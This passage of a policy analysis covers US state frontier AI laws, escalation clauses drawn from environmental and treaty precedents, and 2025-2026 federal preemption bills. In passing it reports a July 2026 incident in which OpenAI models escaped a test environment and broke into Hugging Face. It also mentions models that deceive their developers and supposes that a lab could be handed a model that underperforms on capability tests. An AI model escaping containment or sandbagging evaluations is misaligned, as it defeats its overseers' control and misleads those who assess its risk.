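CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three that became law. Both states have professional legislatures, and Michigan's bill included outside audits, but neither state has enacted a frontier AI law. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The White House told Utah's legislators in February 2026 that it opposed the bill, which died that session. Utah's legislature is part-time, so the bill's failure would be expected from the smoking studies, but pressure from a president of the legislators' own party is a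 more direct explanation.

Illinois legislators also had other frontier AI bills to choose from, but they passed the one closest to what two other states had already enacted. One alternative used the "critical harm" wording of the original RAISE Act and would have accepted compliance with the European Union's safety requirements or an agreement with a federal agency. Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of frontier developers with child safety plans for chatbots. A third repeated SB 53's finding that "additional legislation may be needed" in the future for smaller developers.

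California has not built on its own law in the same way. The Legislature passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but it did not add an audit requirement to SB 53 or extend the list of incidents that developers must report. The state's most important proposals for stricter rules came from the governor's office after the session ended.

Only three of the fifty states have adopted frontier AI laws, which is few even for a kind of law that is only a year old. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills, of which 150, or about one in eight, became law, but most of these deal with narrower matters such as deepfakes. The frontier laws have spread quickly, but only among large states with Democratic governors. Adoption by a smaller or Republican state would be better evidence of diffusion than adoption by another state like the first three.

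Shipan and Volden studied how policies spread from cities to states, but state laws mostly prevent this for frontier AI. California's law overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Chicago therefore cannot test a stricter rule for Illinois to copy. This may be a small loss, since few cities could have regulated frontier developers well, but each state law also prevents local governments from setting stricter rules.

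The step from states to Congress is harder to study because there is only one Congress. Congress is by definition the most professional legislature in the country, so the smoking results would predict a snowball effect. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the frontier provisions of a draft federal bill closely track the three state laws. Even so, whether states could still go further would depend on the bill's preemption clause.

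### Colorado's retreat

Colorado shows that a state can also retreat from its first AI law. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that built or used "high-risk" systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used them would also have to assess the systems' effects and tell people when AI had played a substantial part in a decision against them.

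Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their 2025 session, and in a special session that August they postponed the law until the end of June 2026. In spring 2026, before any of its duties had begun, they replaced it with a narrower law. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them ways to respond, and drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments.

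The law did not spread well to other states either. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas considered a comparable approach before enacting a much narrower law.

Colorado's experience partly supports both sides of the argument. Its first law was ambitious, and the backlash left residents with weaker protection than the legislature had promised, which favours starting with a modest law. But Colorado still has a law, and the state might never have passed the narrower one if the original had not forced businesses to negotiate.

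Colorado's law differed from SB 53 mainly in how many people had a reason to object to it. It applied to employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and the companies that sold them software, so opponents could point to local businesses that it would hurt. SB 53's heaviest duties cover fewer than ten companies, most of which already published something similar to what the law requires. A narrow law is easier to keep, but it doesn't cover most uses of AI.

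Colorado's law was more vulnerable because companies had almost two years to lobby against its duties before they were due to begin. Legislators could postpone them without taking away a benefit that people already had. Illinois has left a similar gap, since its audits do not begin until 2028. MultiState sees the delay as time for the AI safety community to build the auditing expertise the law will need. Developers could use the same eighteen months to ask for a postponement, especially if few qualified auditors are available by then.

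## Laws written to tighten over time

Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 without another vote, unless legislators stop them. This makes the audit requirement an escalation clause, a provision that tightens a law, or forces a decision on whether to tighten it, at a set date or event. Such clauses address the common worry that legislators will never return to a weak first law.

There are five main kinds, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

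| Clause | Who must act for the law to tighten | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on whether to tighten | An office writes a report, then the legislature passes a new law | The law stays as it is |
| Scheduled review | An agency reconsiders the rule by a set date and decides to tighten it | The rule stays as it is, though someone may sue to force a decision |
| Delegated power | An agency chooses to tighten the rule | The rule stays as it is |
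| Strict default | Nobody, because the agency must act to soften the rule | A strict rule takes effect |
| Fixed timetable | Nobody, because the legislature must act to stop it | The law tightens on schedule |

When a law relies on a reporting duty, a scheduled review or a delegated power, companies that oppose stricter rules benefit if no one acts. When it sets a strict default or a fixed timetable, those companies have to persuade someone to act. An expiry date has a similar effect when it ends a limit on regulators, as happened with cigarette advertising in 1969 and would happen under proposals for federal preemption that lapses after three years.

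The default that takes effect when an agency misses a deadline has to be one that companies dislike. Otherwise they gain from the delay, as applicants do under permit laws that treat an application as approved if the agency doesn't decide in time.

### Air quality reviews

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on six common air pollutants at least every five years and revise them where appropriate. The agency rarely keeps to this schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not complete another review for 30 years. Environmental groups sued in 2004, a court order set a deadline, and in October 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90%, from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre.

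The five-year deadline gave those groups grounds to sue. But lead emissions had already fallen by more than 99% since 1970, and the research service attributes little of that drop to the 1978 limit. Most of it came from rules on other car pollutants. Car makers met those rules with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol would have ruined, so the EPA required the sale of unleaded petrol.

Federal agencies often miss deadlines set by Congress. R Street Institute's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says* counted 2,684 deadlines with specific dates over twenty years, of which agencies missed 1,400. Scott Atherley, who did the analysis, largely blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of any consequence for missing them, according to R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015).

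A review can also leave a limit unchanged. Control of the White House mattered more than the five-year review schedule to the limit on fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) recounts that the first Trump administration completed its review in 2020 and kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms. The Biden administration cut it to 9 in 2024 without waiting for the next scheduled review. The second Trump administration then asked a federal appeals court to cancel the tighter limit, but the court upheld it on June 26, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber had challenged the limit and has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

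Environmental groups have mostly stopped suing over late reviews of air quality standards because they expect to dislike the current administration's conclusions, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). By April 2026 the reviews for ozone, sulphur dioxide and lead were overdue, and the EPA had last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011. One group did sue over nitrogen oxides, and the resulting agreement set new deadlines for the EPA (Mitchell Williams, *Clean Air Act*).

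Congress may also change the review schedule. In January 2026 a House committee approved a package of changes to the Clean Air Act on party-line votes (Reilly 2026, *Committee approves Clean Air Act changes in contentious markup*). The changes would let the EPA wait ten years between reviews instead of five, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*.

### Automatic bans on dumping hazardous waste

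Congress had lost patience with the EPA's slow progress on hazardous waste when it passed the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. The law banned companies from putting such waste in or on the ground unless they first treated it to an EPA standard or showed that it would not spread. The bans began on different dates for different wastes. If the EPA had not set a standard for a waste by the final deadline, companies could not legally dump that waste at all.

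The law also contained weaker deadlines, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Wastes | Deadline for the EPA | If the EPA missed it | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | A ban on most land disposal | Issued standards the day before |
| First third of the other wastes known in 1984 | August 8, 1988 | Landfilling only at better-built sites, and only if no practical treatment existed | Issued standards for some of them |
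| All wastes known in 1984 | May 8, 1990 | A ban on all land disposal | Met the deadline |
| Wastes identified after the law passed | Six months after identification | Nothing automatic | Missed deadlines, and finished the rules between 1991 and 1998 after a lawsuit |

EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) called the milder penalty for missing the 1988 deadline a "soft hammer". The agency let this penalty take effect for many wastes. In 1990 it stopped the full ban from taking effect, which would have left companies across the country with nowhere legal to put their waste. The threat of the ban also gave waste companies a reason to supply data and help the EPA finish the rules.

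The EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* says the agency missed its deadlines for the newly identified wastes and agreed to a new schedule after the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The lack of a penalty is the obvious explanation, but the EPA also had only six months to deal with each new waste, compared with five and a half years for the last of the original ones. It might have missed some of the six-month deadlines even under threat of a ban.

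Congress also allowed extensions in case treatment plants were not ready. The EPA could postpone a ban by up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity, and could give one more year, renewable once, to a company with a binding contract to build or obtain capacity. Companies could therefore get more time without asking Congress to amend the law.

Strict defaults may protect rules from lawsuits too. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act set strict mortgage lending requirements that would apply automatically if a new consumer agency did not write rules within 18 months. Lenders supplied data, won some changes and did not sue. Years later, they asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules. The act also required the Federal Reserve to limit the fees banks charge shops for debit card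 payments, but gave no figure. The Federal Reserve proposed a limit of 12 cents per transaction, adopted one of at least 21 cents, and was still in court over it in 2026.

The comparison is imperfect. Merchants who wanted a lower limit brought the debit card lawsuits, and a strict default would have given them even more to gain by overturning the Federal Reserve's rule. Mortgage lenders were also in a weak position to resist regulation so soon after the crisis.

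Strict defaults can pull an agency's staff away from more important work and force the agency to decide before it is ready. Sylvester (2024) prefers ordinary deadlines that courts enforce, while Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, argues for rewarding agencies that finish on time.

### Why the Montreal timetable moved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of a modest agreement that became much stricter. It limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and cleaning solvents. Industrial countries agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989 and cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998.

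Under the treaty, expert panels assess the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then "adjust" this fixed timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions can bind every member. The change takes effect about six months after formal notice, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

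Members used the adjustment procedure almost at once. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010.

The procedure let governments tighten the treaty quickly, but they still had to want to, and new science gave them one reason. Soon after they signed the treaty, measurements from research aircraft linked the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Early that month DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after the panel's report, it announced that it would stop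 making CFCs.

Substitutes gave governments another reason to tighten the limits. Chemical companies had done little work on alternatives in the early 1980s because CFCs were cheap and few customers would have paid more. The 50% cut guaranteed a market for alternatives. DuPont and its competitors invested in replacement refrigerants, and electronics manufacturers found they could clean circuit boards with water or citrus-based solvents, or skip the cleaning. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the treaty's technology panels, which included many industry engineers and could tell governments which cuts were practical.

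This is good evidence that a weak law can lead to a stronger one, because the weak timetable helped create the products that made a strict one affordable. It also helped that richer countries paid developing ones to switch, starting in 1990.

The treaty's adjustment procedure achieved less for methyl bromide, a pesticide, because users had fewer good substitutes. Industrial countries agreed to end most uses by 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It kept some exemptions until 2016.

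For AI, a substitute would be a way to sell equally useful models with much less risk. Better monitoring or stronger isolation of test systems might work for some dangers, and a law that announced future standards could create demand for them. But if a model is dangerous because it is so capable, its developer may have no safer product that is as useful.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to submit a new climate pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Countries write their own pledges and face no penalty for weak ones. In 2020 Brazil kept its percentage target for 2030 but raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions, the baseline for that target, so the new pledge allowed more emissions than the old one. Brazil corrected this in 2023. Only 13 of the 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round of pledges, and the United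 States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement have still become stronger overall. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries met all their pledges, down from 3 to 3.5°C when they adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power probably explain part of the improvement, just as substitutes for CFCs helped countries tighten limits on those chemicals.

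### How the AI laws compare

SB 53 has only the weakest kind of escalation clause. It has the California Department of Technology recommend each year which companies the law should cover. The recommendations take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, and they could change which companies are covered but not what those companies must do.

Legislators considered stronger clauses, but amendments listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the 2030 start date for audits and the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. The final law requires each large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so, as with the Paris pledges, each developer decides whether to strengthen its own commitment.

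SB 53's coverage will change even if legislators leave its definitions alone. As developers use more computing power, more models will pass the computing threshold, and growing companies will pass the revenue threshold. But more efficient training could let a developer build a dangerous model below the computing threshold, and the law would not cover it until legislators acted.

New York's law goes further by letting its new AI office write rules, including on additional reporting. The effect of this delegated power depends on whether the office is willing to use it.

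The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change, and to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can add high-risk uses in areas the act already lists, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The act also set fixed dates for its rules to take effect. The first bans applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

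The EU postponed the high-risk duties six days before that date, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI that took effect on July 27, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the act. The law moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts now has until August 2, 2028, a year longer than before.

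Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed to comply were unfinished. The fixed timetable depended on other bodies finishing this work, and their delay gave companies a good argument for postponement. The American hazardous waste law faced a similar problem when treatment plants were not ready, but Congress had set limits on extensions in advance. The EU had no such provision, so it had to amend the act, and anyone who wanted other changes could ask for them at the same time.

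The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with a grace period until December 2, 2026, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes. The EU added restrictions where public anger was strong and a ban was simple to state, and delayed the duties that needed years of technical preparation.

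The EU's postponement and Colorado's experience suggest that a fixed timetable is most vulnerable just before expensive duties begin. A timetable still helps supporters of regulation, because opponents have to win a vote to stop it. The EU's high-risk duties also remain law, with later dates.

In California, a timetable is harder to undo if voters pass it by ballot initiative, because the Legislature normally cannot amend an initiative without voter approval unless the initiative allows it. Proposition 65, a 1986 initiative on toxic chemicals, allows amendments only by a two-thirds vote of the Legislature and only to further its purposes. But this protection would also make a mistaken timetable harder to correct, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

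### A clause triggered by an incident

A calendar date is a poor guide to how dangerous AI will be when it arrives. A clause could instead respond to an event, such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. California could add a strict default to SB 53 that worked like this:

1. A developer, a victim or an outside evaluator reports that a frontier model has entered a computer system outside its test environment without permission. The report counts even if nobody is hurt.
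2. The Office of Emergency Services has 30 days to reject the report if it is false.
3. From 90 days after the report, no large developer may test a model's hacking ability until an outside auditor has checked that the test environment is properly isolated.
4. The office can narrow or cancel this requirement, but only by publishing its reasons before the 90 days end.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, so the audit requirement would have begun on October 14. Without such a clause, the Legislature has to pass a new law before any audit requirement can begin.

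If the clause takes effect only after an incident, that first incident could be the catastrophe. The clause could also take effect when a model reaches a measured level of ability, such as completing at least half of a secret set of hacking tasks chosen by an outside laboratory. The audits would then start before any attack, but the state would have to trust the test.

Developers could try to avoid either trigger. They might stop looking for incidents, or give the laboratory a version of the model that performs badly. Accepting reports from victims makes incidents harder to hide. Applying the audit requirement to every large developer keeps an honest company from falling behind its rivals because it reported an incident. The laboratory would need access to the same model the company uses, and enough skill to notice if the model was underperforming.

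Measurement is also uncertain even when everyone is honest. Suppose the clause is triggered when a model completes at least half of 50 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still have about a 28% chance of triggering it. With 500 tasks, that chance falls to about 1%. Adding tasks doesn't help if the test measures the wrong abilities, so the office would need to keep its power to cancel a false alarm. One reason to set the threshold low is that a missed danger could kill people, while an unnecessary audit wastes money and time.

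The most difficult objection is that such a clause makes a bill harder to pass. Companies that expect the trigger to be met will oppose the clause almost as strongly as they would oppose the audits. Delaying the audits for years may not help much, since SB 53 lost an audit requirement that was more than four years away.

The earlier break-even example can show how much opposition an escalation clause can provoke before advocates should drop it. A strong law is again worth 1 and a weak one 0.1. Suppose a weak bill without the clause has an 80% chance of passing and, once passed, a 20% chance of leading to a strong law. It is worth 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 0.224. If the clause doubled the chance of a strong law to 40%, the bill would be worth 0.46 once passed, so advocates should insist on the clause as long as the bill's chance of passing stays above about 49%. If the clause raised the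 chance of a strong law only to 25%, that threshold would be about 69%.

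## The contest over federal preemption of AI laws, 2025 to 2026

An escalation clause in a state law has no effect if Congress overrides the law. Members of Congress and the White House have sought limits on state AI laws since May 2025, though by early December 2026 Congress had passed none. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws during this period, so changes in the federal proposals provide some evidence on whether modest state laws prompt a federal limit on how strictly states can regulate AI.

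### Limits on states with little in return

The first attempt at preemption was a moratorium in a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that supporters later cut the period to five years. They offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes, but they could not unite their own party. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. No state had a frontier AI law yet, so SB 53 cannot explain this defeat.

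That November, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December without agreeing on a text. SB 53 had been law for two months by then, but it had not prompted them to propose federal duties for developers.

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on courts and on states' fear of losing money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency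 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on high-risk AI. Colorado replaced the law soon afterwards, though its legislators had already been trying to rewrite it for a year. California's SB 53 stayed in force.

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a four-page framework asking Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, burdening AI "unduly", or penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* found that the framework proposed new duties for developers only on child safety and did not require safety testing of frontier models before release. The phrase "undue burden" comes from court cases in which judges weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but the White House left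 the benefits out of its version of the test.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had worked in the Trump administration, proposed a more even bargain soon after Newsom signed SB 53. His draft law, set out in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Frontier developers would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risk, and companies with widely used language models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave. These federal duties would remain after the limit on states expired. Ball argued that nobody yet knew enough to write good detailed rules, and that many separate state laws could hold back the technology.

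Ball based the frontier disclosure duty on SB 53 and described it as a modest burden in exchange for three years of preemption. The burden was modest partly because California already required similar disclosures from the largest developers. A first law can therefore reduce what companies must give up to get preemption, because Congress can offer the public a duty that sounds like a concession but requires little change from companies.

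### The Great American AI Act

A more substantial offer came on June 4, 2026, when Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would authorise $100 million a year for the center for three years.

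The audits would go further than Illinois's, with auditors checking every six months both whether a developer followed the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. The draft also improved on the states' definition of a critical safety incident by requiring developers to report some events that hurt nobody. But the Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft left out the states' category for models that deceive their developers. A violation, such as failing to publish a framework, could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued.

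In return, for three years states would lose any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

The clause might have overridden much more than those three laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just its stated subject. He cited a Supreme Court case involving a federal law that barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. California had instead banned the sale of certain pork, and the Court struck down the ban because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses. A state law on chatbots could fail for the same reason if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly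 override California's law on disclosing training data and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

He was more worried about losing the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more dangerous. He called the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed but judged the whole bill "net-negative" because of its preemption clause.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of large technology companies, made the same complaint in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a non-starter. NetChoice, a technology industry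 group, broadly supported the effort but disliked what it called an "aggressive auditing regime".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier provisions in seven weeks and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited that week's news of a model escaping its test environment.

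The new bill would override fewer state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the preemption clause's targets.

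Several federal duties became stricter:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out.
- A loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if it caused no injury, so a case like the Hugging Face attack would probably count.
- The government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
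- The very largest developers would need continuous outside verification, with access to unredacted records at any time.
- The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, on a final one.

No state frontier AI law grants a power like the last one. In this respect the FRONTIER Act is more like the 1990 nutrition labelling law, which replaced state rules with a demanding federal standard, than the 1965 cigarette law.

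But the FRONTIER Act could still limit later regulation. In the June draft, the preemption clause and the federal standards center's authority would both have expired after three years. That would have given both companies and safety groups a reason to return to Congress, as the tobacco industry and its opponents did before the cigarette law's expiry date in 1969. The sponsors later narrowed the clause but gave the act no expiry date.

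According to the sponsors' summary, the bill also let the responsible official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine who is covered, which would exempt some developers. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to amend the law to impose the heavier duties on a smaller company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

The clause would probably block California's latest proposal to require independent tests of models, because it covers outside verification. It does not mention the state's proposals for minimum safety standards or emergency shutdowns, so California could argue that it was still free to adopt them. The narrow clause might remove the states' mild rules and leave room for some of the strictest. A developer would reply that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree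 even if no clause expressly barred such orders.

### How opinion divided

The rewrite changed several groups' positions. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act as the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had judged the draft harmful but called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". That comment appears in *What They're Saying*, from the same office, a collection of praise chosen by the bill's sponsor. Some of the favorable comments came with conditions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing frontier AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

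ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised the same problem. Preemption would begin at once, but the federal market for auditors would take years to set up. A similar gap followed the federal law on genetically engineered food. The bill gave the government 180 days to write its rules on auditors but set no strict default if the government missed the deadline.

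ARI also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An outside verifier would assess this for the largest companies, but no outsider would have to approve a release in advance.

On September 16, ARI and other groups sent a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had both campaigned for SB 1047. Winning modest state laws had not lowered their demands, and they now asked Congress for more than any state had enacted.

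The developers' own position is less clear. OpenAI had suggested in the spring that Congress build on the state laws. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it was under existing law, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation.

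Anthropic had supported SB 53, so its draft is some of the best evidence that a company can back a modest state law and then seek a weak federal one. But it was a discussion draft, and Anthropic might have accepted changes. Hashim's warning about what would happen after it passed is a prediction. Safety groups also criticised the draft too widely for Congress to mistake it for a proposal of theirs.

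### From a ban to a floor

Senators were meanwhile discussing a bill that went further than the FRONTIER Act. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed about who should test the models.

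Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had led the vote against the 2025 moratorium, had already included a duty of care in her plan for a national AI law, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update would turn the federal rules into a minimum that states could exceed. The same day, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as broad safety legislation.

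| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal duties for developers | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years and later five | None | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | None agreed | House leaders dropped it |
| Executive order, December 11, 2025 | No laws directly, but they faced lawsuits and the loss of broadband money | None | In force |
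| White House framework, March 20, 2026 | Laws on AI development and laws that "unduly" burden AI | Mostly child safety | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 4 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months | FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, permanently | Similar duties with minimum standards, plus emergency orders | Not passed |
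| Senate draft, September | State AI laws, with no published text to show which ones | Duty of care, and government power to block models | No published text |
| FRONTIER Act update, November 19 | Little, because states could require more | Revised version of the July duties | Summary released |
| SAFE AI Act, November 19 | Outline only | Outline only | Outline released |

### Did the state laws raise the price of preemption?

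The federal offers became much more generous to supporters of regulation over eighteen months. Members of Congress took text from the state laws, as the ceiling argument predicts, but the bills that used it also added stricter duties.

Bullock found that the June draft copied some transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from SB 53. It also used the states' computing threshold and closely followed their definition of catastrophic risk. Borrowing from state law spared the draft's sponsors some negotiation, as it had spared legislators in Illinois.

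It is less certain that the state laws made Congress offer more. They gave critics a standard to measure each federal bill against. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Before SB 53, a federal disclosure law would have been a gain for people who wanted regulation, but once three states had such laws, preempting them with the same federal law would have been a loss. Congress therefore had to add audits, minimum standards or emergency powers to make preemption look like a fair trade.

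The timing also suggests other causes. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, but the executive order that December and the White House framework in March 2026 still offered almost nothing on catastrophic risk. The large change came between March 20 and June 4. During that time, New York finished its law and the Illinois legislature passed one, but Anthropic also announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the June draft.

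Her account matters because she was the Democrat Obernolte had spent months looking for. She cited a new danger, rather than saying that the state laws made a national standard necessary, so those laws were probably not why she agreed to work on the proposal. They may still have affected her terms, including the audits.

Senate procedure is another explanation. After the moratorium failed in the budget bill, supporters of preemption needed 60 votes in the Senate to pass an ordinary bill. Republicans had 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats, who would want something in return. Preemption would therefore have required more concessions after July 2025 even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. The 60-vote requirement explains why Republicans had to bargain, but not why they offered so little until spring.

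The companies also had a growing reason to seek federal preemption. Because the three state laws were so alike, preemption would mainly have protected developers from future state laws, and each serious AI incident made such laws more likely. State laws and AI incidents probably strengthened this reason together, since an incident alarms an industry more if a state is ready to respond to it.

### The midterm elections

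The elections of November 3, 2026 are the most obvious explanation for the final change in the table. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trahan released her update sixteen days after the vote. In July she had needed Republican support even to get a hearing, and had accepted a ceiling on state rules in three areas. After the election she could expect her own party to run the committees.

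State law on frontier AI had hardly changed in the meantime. New York and Illinois had finished their laws before the July bill. ARI, AVERI and others had criticised preemption before the election. Their arguments may have helped persuade her, but the election gave her more freedom to act on them.

The midterms cannot explain the changes in June and July, when Republicans controlled both chambers, or the Senate talks, in which the Republican majority leader was already discussing a power to block models. Politicians may have anticipated the result, but that would better explain why Republicans hurried to pass preemption than why Democrats were willing to grant it.

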